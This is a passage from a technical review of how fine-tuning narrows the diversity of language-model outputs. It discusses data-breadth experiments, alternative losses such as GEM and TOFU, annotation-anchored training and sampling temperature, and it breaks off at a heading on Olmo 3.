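Springer and colleagues drew training sets of about 200,000 stories in which every permitted topic was equally common. Sets with 5, 14 and 48 topics had topic entropies of 2.32, 3.81 and 5.58 bits. They built similar sets with 8, 12 and 23 personas, with persona entropies of 3.00, 3.58 and 4.52 bits. They then fine-tuned their 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set, sampled stories at temperature 1, and had the same judge as before label them.

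After standard SFT, the entropy of the generated stories followed that of the training stories, for both topics and personas. Annotation-anchored models were much less sensitive to the training stories' entropy.

The model, the loss function and the number of examples were the same throughout, so the difference must come mainly from the data. The correlation between likelihood and diversity might instead arise because training moves models' parameters far from their pretrained values, but this explanation is weakened because a model trained on 5 topics goes through as many stories as one trained on 48. The learning rate may have differed between training sets, since Springer and colleagues normally choose it by validation perplexity, but such differences are unlikely to have produced the same ordering for both topics and personas.

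The experiment illustrates how less varied training data can lower both loss and diversity. When a model fits its data perfectly, the topic accounts for 2.32 bits of the loss on each story from the five-topic set and 5.58 bits on each story from the 48-topic set. If the wording is equally predictable in both sets, the model trained on five topics has a loss about 3.3 bits per story lower on its own held-out data, and it also generates fewer kinds of story.

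Some topics overlap, so the true range is somewhat smaller than the number of topics. A judge could easily confuse "treasure hunts" with "hidden treasures", which are both among the five topics, or "space exploration" with "outer space", which are both among the fourteen. But each larger set includes every topic in the smaller ones, so the sets differ in breadth and not in the kind of story.

### Choices without a stated reason

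Unlike a story, which can be about any topic, a mathematical solution often depends on an early choice that can be wrong. Training data usually show only the choice that worked, without the reason for it. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) call such a choice a "fork in the road". They propose that models trained on many of these unexplained choices learn to commit to one path for irrelevant reasons, which lowers pass@k.

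They tested this with an artificial task. Each problem lists equations such as m = n + 12 and l = n + 19, and asks for the value of one variable. The equations form two chains that start from the same known variable, and the target is at the end of one of them. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the solutions in three ways:

- *Forward:* the solution starts from the known variable and goes straight down the correct chain, without explaining why it chose that chain.
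- *Reverse:* the solution starts from the target and works backwards, so there is only one possible next step each time.
- *Forward with a reason:* the solution first lists the variables that the target depends on, names the correct branch, and then proceeds as in the forward version.

Two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, were trained on 6,400 problems for 16 epochs. With reverse solutions, both models soon reached nearly perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, and it fell more for larger k. With the reason added, pass@k no longer fell, and the smaller model's pass@1 rose from 74% after one epoch to 93% after sixteen, while its pass@32 rose from 99% to 100%.

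Nguyen and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to its first step rose sharply during training on forward solutions. By the end, the model was highly confident in that step whether it had picked the right chain or the wrong one. Listing the same equations in a different order could change which chain it picked.

This is a form of memorisation, as a simple calculation shows. A model that can't tell which of the two chains is right minimises its loss by giving each a probability of one half. Its loss on the choice is then 1 bit, and eight attempts include the right chain 99.6% of the time. If it instead gives one chain a probability of 99%, and that chain is right for only half of new problems, its loss on the choice is 3.3 bits and eight attempts include the right chain only 54% of the time. On the training problems, however, a model that has memorised the right chains can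 bring this part of the loss close to zero.

We learn less from this task about variety among good answers, because each problem has only one correct chain. The variety the model lost came from splitting its answers between two guesses. Once the solutions contained a reason, the model could work out the right chain and no longer had to guess. The reason also teaches the model how to search, because it traces the chain back from the target instead of only marking the choice.

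Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. After one epoch of SFT, it reduced coverage in models trained on forward solutions but not in those trained on reverse solutions.

### Variety within a problem and across a dataset

Nguyen and colleagues' second experiment used GSM8K questions, which a model can solve either in prose or by writing a short Python program. They built two datasets, each with half its solutions in prose and half in code. In one, each question had only one kind of solution, and in the other, every question had both. They fine-tuned several small models on each dataset and sampled 64 solutions to every question in the GSM8K test set.

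When the training data had one method per question, pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@k at large k rose at first and then fell sharply. When the data had both methods for every question, pass@k was stable across epochs, apart from a small drop at large k. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved the same way.

Models trained with one method per question used code in almost all their answers to many test questions, and prose in almost all their answers to many others. Models trained with both methods per question split their answers to each test question much more evenly between code and prose.

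This is the effect of training on one response per prompt. The model can lower its loss by up to 1 bit per solution by memorising which method goes with each question, but not if the question appears with both methods. Sha and colleagues' tic-tac-toe models showed a similar contrast between training on one optimal move and training on all optimal moves.

A model that commits to one method per problem can solve fewer problems over several attempts, even if it uses both methods equally often overall. Suppose that on some problems one method works 30% of the time and the other never works, and that the model can't tell which one works. If it picks one method at random for each problem and sticks to it, it solves 49% of these problems within ten attempts. If it picks at random again for every attempt, it solves 80%, although pass@1 is 15% in both cases.

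If the two datasets contained equal numbers of solutions, the one with both methods had half as many different questions, so its better coverage can't be due to a wider range of questions.

*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) reports a similar experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Each training solution used either depth-first search, which follows one sequence of steps to its end before trying another, or breadth-first search, which explores several sequences at once. About 97,000 training problems came with a depth-first solution and 65,000 with a breadth-first one.

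On many test problems, the fine-tuned models mostly used one of two algorithms. Making the two equally common in the training data reduced this tendency, but the models still strongly favored one algorithm on many problems, and pass@k did not improve. Balancing the dataset as a whole was evidently not enough to make the models use both algorithms evenly on each problem.

Wu and colleagues then labeled each training solution with the algorithm it used, and generated half of the attempts at each test problem with each label. Both algorithms now appeared about equally often on each problem, which usually raised pass@k. Training a separate model for each algorithm worked better, raising pass@1024 by up to 8 percentage points on ordinary problems and up to 20 points on problems that only one of the algorithms could reliably solve.

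Even training on several solutions per question may not keep a model's generations diverse. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT merged distinct ways of reasoning that a different loss function kept apart.

The model still retains the suppressed methods, however. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on another mathematics dataset until pass@k at large k had fallen. They then made each answer begin with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random, which recovered much of the lost coverage. They see this as evidence that the first few words determine the method. But after eight epochs, raising the temperature to 1.3 worked about as well, with pass@64 of 90% for one model and 80% for the other, compared with 91% and 79% for random first tokens. The first token may therefore matter less than they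 suggest.

### More solutions with the same method

Extra solutions to a problem add little variety if they all use the same strategy. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,600 mathematics problems that each had at least ten model-written solutions. For 58% of the problems, a language model classified all the solutions as following essentially the same strategy.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 examples at a time, either 300 problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three solutions each. To choose varied solutions, they had a language model summarise each solution as a few steps, then measured how closely the steps of one solution matched those of another. The table gives pass@16 on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test.

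| Training examples | Pass@16 |
|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three varied solutions each | 77.4% |
| 100 problems chosen for variety, three random solutions each | 78.4% |
| 100 problems chosen for variety, three varied solutions each | 79.3% |

Training on three random solutions per problem was no better than training on one. Most of the gain came from choosing problems that people can solve in different ways, and those problems may also be better training material for other reasons. The gains are also small, since 2 points on this test is fewer than three of its 134 problems. Across three tests, training on the most varied examples raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points over training on one solution per problem.

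On test problems that a model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, training on varied examples led to more varied correct solutions than training on single solutions did. On problems that a model nearly always solved, it led to less varied ones.

More varied data can also fail to improve coverage if some of it is less useful. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Pass@k was similar to or lower than that of a model trained only on the better teacher's solutions. Labelling each training solution with its teacher, then generating equal numbers of solutions with each label, gave better results than using either teacher alone. The models could therefore learn something useful from both teachers, but ordinary training on the mixture didn't make full use of it.

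### Fine-tuning on a model's own varied solutions

The data-breadth explanation also predicts that fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more varied than they were at the start. The clearest example comes from Fithian and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming solutions it had written itself. Training on deliberately different solutions raised pass@100 far more than training on independent ones.

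On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems with extra tests, pass@100 rose from 85.1% to 96.0%. To check whether the programs really differed, Fithian and colleagues compared their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore details such as variable names. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the average difference between two working solutions to the same problem.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After training on independent solutions | After training on varied solutions | The varied solutions themselves |
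|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.264 | 0.403 |
| MBPP+ | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.286 | 0.453 |
| DS-1000 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.308 | 0.325 |

Even a model that copied the training solutions perfectly would not reach the scores in the last column. Each problem had five solutions, so two random draws would pick the same one at least a fifth of the time. This limits such a model to about 0.32 on HumanEval+, 0.36 on MBPP+ and 0.26 on DS-1000. The fine-tuned model came fairly close to the first two limits and exceeded the third, which is possible because it also varied its own versions of each approach.

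When Fithian and colleagues trained on half the problems in each benchmark and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose, from 88.8% to 95.6% on HumanEval+ and from 52.3% to 69.6% on DS-1000, so the model had not merely memorised several answers to each problem. Raising the temperature of the original model was less effective. At the best of twelve settings, pass@100 on HumanEval+ was 91.0% and the structural score was 0.175.

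How much a model gained depended on how varied its solutions were to begin with. Among nine models from several developers, the six with the most uniform solutions gained 2.8 to 21.5 points of pass@100. Models that already wrote fairly varied solutions did not gain. This is consistent with the effect depending on the gap between the model and its data, although nine models are too few to establish the exact relationship.

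Fithian and colleagues also measured validation loss on varied solutions to held-out problems. On HumanEval+, validation loss after one, two and three epochs was 0.409, 0.389 and 0.444, and pass@100 was 95.7%, 96.3% and 95.5%. The epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best for coverage on MBPP+. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that validation loss can identify the best epoch for coverage.

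The comparison with the original model is much stronger evidence. Training to the lowest validation loss more than tripled that model's structural score on HumanEval+, so a lower post-training loss does not always mean less varied outputs.

It fits the data-breadth explanation, however, because the held-out solutions were varied. The model could lower its loss on them only by spreading its probability over more approaches. Skobelev and colleagues found the same kind of widening with survey answers.

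In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a less clear-cut example of training on a model's own answers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the MATH dataset and saved ten checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint answered the training problems, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of those answers and the reference solutions.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Entropy of answers |
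|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Standard SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| Mixture of checkpoint answers and references | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

The mixture preserved more variety than standard SFT and gave much better coverage. But the standard model had probably overfitted badly. Its pass@1 matches the checkpoint at step 5,000, when validation loss had risen to 0.98 from a low of 0.44 at step 1,000. Stopping earlier might therefore account for part of the benefit. Both fine-tuned models had lower entropy than the original model but higher coverage, so some of the variety they lost must have been wrong answers.

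### Mixed general-purpose data

These experiments control one or two kinds of variation, such as the topic of a story or the method of a solution. A general-purpose collection such as Tulu 3 covers many kinds of request, and its responses can vary in many ways at once. Measuring its breadth would require grouping similar prompts and counting the different kinds of response in each group. The topics in SimpleStories were also equally common by design, whereas a few topics may dominate ordinary data.

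One part of a mixed dataset can also affect what a model learns from another. For instance, thousands of cautious answers to safety questions might make a model's stories more uniform, even if the stories in the data are varied. None of the controlled experiments tests for this. In released models, the breadth of the data changes along with other factors. Karouzos and colleagues think data from many sources probably explains why Olmo 3 regained some lost diversity during one training stage, but they could not isolate that cause.

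*Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), reports the closest test on a broad mixture. They assembled more than 90 tasks with many possible answers, including survey opinions, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence described a task and then gave examples of its outputs in random order. The models trained for one epoch to predict these outputs, using ordinary cross-entropy loss.

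Sorensen and colleagues then gave models 22 new tasks and counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts. With only a description of the task, their version of Gemma 3 12B produced 40.5 on average, while the base model and Google's instruction-tuned version each produced at most 6.2. Much of the improvement over base models came from following the description, since fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. The gap was smaller when the prompt also included three examples. Averaged over three model families, their fine-tuned models then produced 49.2 different valid answers and the base models 44.2.

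The fine-tuned models also had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons on five new sets of multiple-choice questions. Fitting broad data can therefore lower the loss on new tasks and still leave a model with a wide range of valid answers.

To isolate the effect of the data, Sorensen and colleagues trained other models on 3,900 sequences in the same format. Some were trained on tasks that mostly test knowledge or skill, and others on the varied tasks. Given only a description, the models trained on varied tasks produced an average of 21.8 different valid answers, compared with 12.7 for the models trained on knowledge and skill tasks. Given a description and three examples, the two groups had similar averages, at 40.8 and 39.5.

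The results for ordinary chat requests were mixed. Human judges assessed the Gemma models' answers to two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. On one set, the model trained on varied tasks gave more distinct usable answers than both the base model and the instruction-tuned model. On the other, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues had not trained it for chat, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to follow such instructions from broad data and remain as varied.

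## Experiments that change the training objective

Other researchers have changed the loss instead of the data. Cross-entropy lowers the score of every token except the one in the data, no matter how confident the model already is. It also trains the choice of subject along with the wording. Researchers can roughly test how much each of these features contributes to the drop in diversity by removing it.

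### GEM and the penalty on alternatives

Li and colleagues object to the first two features and propose a replacement loss called GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization). In its simplest form, GEM lowers only the score of the model's currently most probable token, and it stops once the token in the data becomes the most probable.

The general version replaces this strict rule with a gradual one. It computes a sharpened copy s of the model's probabilities p:

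s(j) = p(j)^(1/β) / Σ p(i)^(1/β)

Cross-entropy lowers each alternative's score in proportion to p, while GEM lowers it in proportion to s, so GEM lowers common alternatives more than cross-entropy does and rare ones less. In the earlier four-token example, cross-entropy changed the scores in proportion to −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. GEM's changes depend on the setting β, which lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues use, they are −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. At β = 0 they are −1, 0, +1 and 0, which is the simple rule, and at β = 1 GEM is the same as cross-entropy.

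The difference is larger when the model is already confident. If the token in the data has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, cross-entropy changes each score by 0.01, while GEM changes it by 0.0014.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this is a familiar loss in another form. They take ordinary cross-entropy, calculate it on the sharpened probabilities, and multiply by β:

loss = −β log s(token in the data)

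Differentiating log s with respect to the tokens' scores produces a factor of 1/β, which the β in front cancels. The gradient is then s minus the data's proportions, exactly as in GEM. Training with GEM therefore amounts to computing cross-entropy at a temperature of β and then sampling at a temperature of 1. (Li and colleagues' experiments used a slightly modified version of GEM, for which this is only approximately true.)

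The equivalence also implies that, with unlimited data and training, GEM's sharpened probabilities match the data, so the model's unsharpened probabilities are a flattened version of the data. An ordinary model trained to its own optimum would give the same flattened probabilities if sampled at a temperature of 1/β, or about 1.43. GEM slows memorisation, but with only one response per prompt and endless training, it would still put all the probability on that response for any β above zero.

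In practice, fine-tuning stops long before either limit. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers to general requests. Average next-token entropy on held-out examples was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, pass@100 was 75.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, while pass@1 was almost identical (32.7% and 32.6%). Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and adding noise to the model's inputs, raised pass@100 by about one point at most.

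The gain in variety of meaning was smaller. On 100 chat prompts, an embedding-based diversity score was 13.9 for the cross-entropy model and 15.4 for the GEM model. The base model, which received five example answers in its prompt, scored 14.2. Cross-entropy therefore reduced diversity only slightly on this test, and most of the extra next-token entropy probably produced different wording rather than different meanings. Some of GEM's advantage may also come from less memorisation over the three epochs. A comparison with cross-entropy training stopped after one epoch would show whether it does.

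### Why more entropy is not enough

A simpler approach keeps cross-entropy and adds a bonus for high entropy. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model inserted fragments of code and foreign words into otherwise normal sentences. They attribute this to the bonus's gradient, which grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. But Klypa and Cherednichenko show that the gradient with respect to the model's scores (logits) shrinks to zero in that case.

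An entropy bonus produces nonsense because it pushes the scores of very rare tokens up more than cross-entropy pushes them down. For a rare token with probability p, cross-entropy pushes the score down by p, while a bonus with weight w pushes it up by w × p × (−ln p − H), where H is the current entropy in nats. Both pushes are tiny, but the upward one is larger whenever −ln p is greater than 1/w + H. With the weight of 0.1 that Li and colleagues chose and an entropy of 0.4 nats, this is true of every token with a probability below about 0.00003. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point in a sentence.

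Xu and colleagues think GEM also leaves too much probability on irrelevant tokens. Their method, TS2, trains with sparsemax, which turns scores into probabilities and gives exactly zero to tokens that score far below the top ones. Once the correct token's score is at least 1 higher than every other token's, sparsemax gives it all the probability and the sparsemax loss stops changing the scores. The model then generates text with softmax, the usual conversion, which still gives a token scoring 1 lower a 27% chance if it is the only alternative.

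But with a large vocabulary, thousands of irrelevant tokens could also keep some probability this way. Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the probability of tokens that sparsemax sets to zero, and report better accuracy and diversity than with earlier losses. The penalty partly undoes the early stop, because it becomes ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by a chosen weight, when the correct token is the only one with any sparsemax probability. It then lowers the probability of good alternatives as well as bad ones.

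### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where researchers use it when some kinds of object are much rarer than others in the training images. It reduces the weight of examples that the model already predicts well:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and γ sets the strength of the effect. When the data give one correct token at each position, the update points in the same direction as under cross-entropy but is multiplied by

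g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

With γ = 3, which Klypa and Cherednichenko chose after testing several values, g is 1.29 when p is 0.1 and 0.004 when p is 0.9. They combine this weighting with GEM in a loss they call TOFU, for Tempered Focal:

loss = −g(p, γ) × β × log s

Training treats g as a fixed number at each step. It depends on the original probability p rather than the sharpened one because sharpening makes small probabilities even smaller, which would give the hardest tokens too much weight. The table shows how strongly each loss raises the correct token's score when there is only one alternative.

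| Probability of correct token | Cross-entropy | GEM (β = 0.8) | Focal loss (γ = 3) | TOFU (β = 0.8, γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

Much like the coverage loss, focal loss almost stops training on tokens the model already predicts well, but it hardly changes how fast the model learns tokens it predicts badly.

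When several responses are possible, focal loss, like GEM, leads to a flatter distribution than the one in the data. The next table shows the proportions that minimise each loss on the narrow data from the earlier story example, in which four of the base model's eight settings never appear.

| Loss | Forest | Castle, village and sea (each) | Other four settings | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
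| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.36 |
| GEM (β = 0.7) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Focal loss (γ = 3) | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.84 |

Neither altered loss preserves story settings that are absent from the data. If a model trained with either one still writes about spaceships, that is because training ended before those stories disappeared.

### Results for six models

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. They trained for a single epoch, so repeated examples cannot explain the narrowing. One test asked for endings to 100 short stories, and the other used 129 short everyday prompts. For each prompt, they drew ten responses at temperature 1 and calculated Self-BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means more alike. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated quality from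 0 to 5. These are the results for Mistral-12B:

| Training | Self-BLEU, short stories | Quality | Self-BLEU, small prompts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Focal loss avoided about half of the increase in Self-BLEU on both tests. GEM avoided 74% of it on stories and 53% on small prompts, while TOFU avoided 88% and 73%. All three kept most of the improvement in quality. The same ranking held for most of the other models, and TOFU had the lowest Self-BLEU of the three every time.

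They also tested a loss from *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) that drops tokens the model already predicts well. It reduced Mistral-12B's Self-BLEU on stories to 3.7, far below the base model's level, but quality fell to 2.5. Self-BLEU measures only the overlap between generations, so incoherent text can also score low.

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised Self-BLEU in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, where Self-BLEU fell from 24.9 to 22.3. This model had already received some post-training. Before fine-tuning, it repeatedly produced step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story, so its outputs were unusually alike. On small prompts, its Self-BLEU rose from 31.5 to 44.9.

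Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, but NoveltyBench, which uses a trained classifier to count distinct answers among ten, gave similar results. Mistral-12B averaged 6.6 distinct answers when trained with cross-entropy, 7.4 with focal loss, 8.0 with GEM and 8.2 with TOFU. The benchmark's usefulness score barely changed. When the fine-tuning data was UltraFeedback instead of Alpaca, however, the usefulness score was lower with TOFU (2.6) than with cross-entropy (3.2).

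In a sample of jokes from Mistral-12B, seven of the cross-entropy model's ten were versions of two jokes, one about atoms and one about a chicken at a séance. The TOFU model's jokes were much more varied, but some made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight "because they have nine lives".

In mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models on 100,000 worked solutions and sampled 16 answers per problem. TOFU had the highest coverage in all nine combinations of model and test, but lower average accuracy than cross-entropy in eight. On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 88.0% coverage and 46.8% average accuracy with TOFU, compared with 81.7% and 60.1% with cross-entropy. GEM had lower coverage than cross-entropy on GSM8K for all three models.

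The cross-entropy models generated answers at temperature 1 and the others at 0.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko used the lower temperature because results for GEM and TOFU varied too much between runs at 1. Temperature affects both accuracy and coverage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Testing every loss at several temperatures would separate the two effects.

### Neglect and forgetting, or narrow data?

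Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that fine-tuning reduces diversity because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets what it learned in pretraining. In TOFU, they use focal loss to address the neglect and GEM to address the forgetting. Each helps alone and the combination helps more, so they conclude that both causes are real.

The results don't separate the causes that clearly. Both losses leave a model less confident, which would make its outputs more varied regardless of what had narrowed them. Focal loss also weights tokens by how well the model predicts them, not by how rare they are, so a common pattern that the model hasn't learned gets as much weight as a rare one. On short stories, TOFU brought Self-BLEU below the base model's level for four of the six models, meaning their stories were more varied than the base model's. This looks more like a general flattening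 of the output distribution than a recovery of lost diversity.

A model could lose diversity because it neglects rare patterns in its data or because the data themselves are narrow. If it neglects rare patterns, it is less varied than its data, so a better fit should make it more varied. If the data are narrow, the model ends up about as varied as they are, and a better fit makes a broad base model less varied. Springer and colleagues found that higher likelihood correlated with lower diversity, which supports the second explanation. In survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, ordinary cross-entropy made overly uniform models more varied, which also shows that the loss doesn't necessarily reduce diversity when the data are broad.

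A direct test would use stories with known but unequal topic frequencies. If a topic makes up 2% of a model's training stories but only 0.5% of the stories it generates, the model underrepresents that topic. The SimpleStories experiment can't show this because its topics were all equally common.

Forgetting is closer to the narrow-data account, since both concern kinds of answer that are missing from the fine-tuning data. The difference is that a model that forgets loses the ability to give those answers, while in the narrow-data account it just stops choosing them. The evidence on loss of ability is mixed. Li and colleagues found that average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points after training with cross-entropy and by 0.3 after GEM, and that GEM changed the model's parameters less. But Klypa and Cherednichenko found that models trained with TOFU did about as well on two tests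 of knowledge as those trained with cross-entropy, so the extra variety from TOFU doesn't seem to come from remembering more facts.

### Annotation-anchored training

The altered losses apply to every token, whether it determines the subject of a story or only its phrasing. Annotation-anchored training, the method that Springer and colleagues propose, keeps ordinary cross-entropy but stops it from training the choice of subject. In the notation used earlier, the model keeps its distribution of meanings, R, from pretraining and learns only the wording, Q, from the fine-tuning data. The method has three steps:

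1. *Annotated pretraining.* Another language model writes short tags for each chunk of the pretraining text, such as "topic: family relationships" or "action: departure". The new model trains on the tags followed by the chunk, so it learns both which tags are likely to come next and how to write text that fits them.
2. *Masked tags in fine-tuning.* Each example consists of a prompt, tags for the response, and the response itself. The loss covers only the response. In 0.3% of examples, it also covers the names of the tags, such as "topic", but not their values, which keeps the format stable.
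3. *Sampled tags in use.* Given a new prompt, the model first generates its own tags and then a response to match. The user sees only the response.

The next table compares the semantic entropy of stories from the annotation-anchored models with the scores given earlier for the standard models. The last column shows the anchored models' results when they wrote stories without generating tags first.

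| Parameters | Standard base model | Standard SFT | Annotated base model | Annotation-anchored | Anchored, no tags in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 8.51 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 8.27 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.27 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, the anchored model scored 8.30 on diversity, compared with 6.88 after standard SFT and 8.56 for the standard base model. It closed about 85% of the gap between those two, while the smaller models closed 73% and 56%. Masking the tags doesn't freeze the parameters that produce them, because those parameters also produce the response. In the two smaller models, diversity still fell by about 0.6 during fine-tuning.

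Without tags, the largest anchored model's score dropped to 7.01, close to that of standard SFT. The same weights can therefore produce either varied or uniform stories, depending on whether the model generates tags first. This is evidence against the idea that narrowing always erases what a model has learned, although the model was never trained to respond without tags during fine-tuning.

A second ablation (a test that removes part of a method) skipped annotated pretraining. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, between standard SFT's 6.64 and the full method's 7.67. But Springer and colleagues also trained this model on the tags instead of masking them, so the drop from 7.67 could come from either change. They don't report results for annotated pretraining with unmasked tags, which would show how much the masking itself matters.

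Fine-tuning on more examples, or fitting them better, made the anchored models' stories more varied, whereas it made stories less varied with standard SFT. Masking alone would explain why a better fit didn't reduce variety, but not why it increased it. The increase probably comes from the response following the tags more closely, so that a wide range of tags produces a wide range of stories instead of the model's usual one. Whether lower loss reduces diversity therefore seems to depend on whether the loss trains the choice of subject.

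The gain in diversity didn't clearly reduce ability. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3% for the largest anchored model and 62.4% for the standard one, and at smaller sizes the two kinds of model were also within about 1.5 points of each other. The largest anchored model did worse on seven of the nine tests, mostly by 1 to 3 points, but an 8-point lead on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, brought its average close to the standard model's. On GSM8K, it solved 36.4% of problems and the standard model solved 35.4%.

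The same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories and rated their quality, which could favour the anchored models. The anchored model was still more varied with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but the gap was half as large.

The method's main drawback is that it requires pretraining a new model. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Tagging would take a smaller share of the total compute for larger models, because developers can reuse the tags and pretraining compute grows faster than the amount of text. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, tags also replaced some of the ordinary text in a fixed training budget. Every answer requires extra tokens for the tags. The tags preserve variety only in the features they describe. For mathematics, Springer and colleagues suggest tagging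 the proof strategy or key idea, but they haven't tested this.

### Why raising the temperature is not an equivalent remedy

Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs more varied without retraining, but it doesn't replace changing the training objective. It keeps all tokens in the same order of probability and makes unlikely tokens more probable whether or not they make sense.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes how a model typically puts most of its probability on very few tokens, even when many are equally valid, and spreads the rest over a long tail. Each invalid token in the tail is very unlikely, but there are so many that their total probability grows quickly with temperature.

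Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90%, another valid token has 9%, and 100,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the second valid token's probability from 9% to 11%, but the invalid tokens' total rises from 1% to 12%. At 1.5, that total is about two thirds. Software can exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, but this also removes valid tokens that have become just as unlikely.

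Temperature also acts on every token, while only a few tokens determine what a story is about. In the earlier 200-token example, the setting accounted for 3 bits of a 400-bit loss. Raising the temperature to make the setting less predictable would mostly make the wording more random. Tags avoid this by letting the model vary the subject before it starts to write.

GPT-5.4's diversity scores for Springer and colleagues' largest models show the limit in practice:

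| Temperature | Standard SFT | Annotation-anchored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.07 | 7.13 |
| 0.9 | 6.88 | 8.36 |
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 8.10 |
| 1.05 | 6.94 | 7.39 |
| 1.1 | 6.41 | 6.80 |

The standard model's diversity peaked at temperature 1 and then fell, perhaps because the judge gave many incoherent stories the same labels. It stayed below the anchored model's scores at temperatures 0.9 and 1.0, no matter which temperature the standard model used. Judged quality also fell as the temperature rose.

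Models can write working programs at higher temperatures, at least when the sampling software excludes the least likely tokens. When Fithian and colleagues raised the temperature of their original model, coverage on HumanEval+ peaked at a temperature of 2.6 and then dropped steeply. The peak was not clearly lower than the coverage the model reached after training on varied solutions, because the confidence intervals overlap. But the original model's working programs were still less varied in structure, so raising the temperature had recovered more of the coverage than of the variety.

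It is less clear that GEM does more than a higher sampling temperature would, because a fully trained GEM model would give the same result as a fully trained cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature. Li and colleagues argue that the two differ in practice, because a higher temperature raises the probability of the whole tail after training, whereas GEM preserves plausible alternatives during training. Verine and colleagues similarly argue that raising the temperature often fails to widen coverage unless the model was trained for it. The most direct check would be to sample a cross-entropy model at 1.43 times the temperature used for a GEM model trained with β = 0.7, then compare the quality and variety of their answers.

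## What released models show

The experiments on training data and objectives mostly used small models and short fine-tuning runs. A released chat model has usually gone through SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, with far more data at each stage. Released models can show how much diversity post-training removes in total, and sometimes which stage removes it. They rarely show whether a lower loss was the cause, because developers seldom publish losses and often keep the data private.

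Early studies mostly attributed the loss of diversity to reward-based training. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects people's preferences between answers, had less varied outputs than models trained only with SFT. Their comparison started from SFT models, so it couldn't measure how much diversity SFT had already removed. In 2024, O'Mahony and colleagues also traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward-based stage. Results from a model family with public checkpoints from every stage have since suggested that SFT plays a larger role than it had seemed to.

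### Olmo 3, stage by stage

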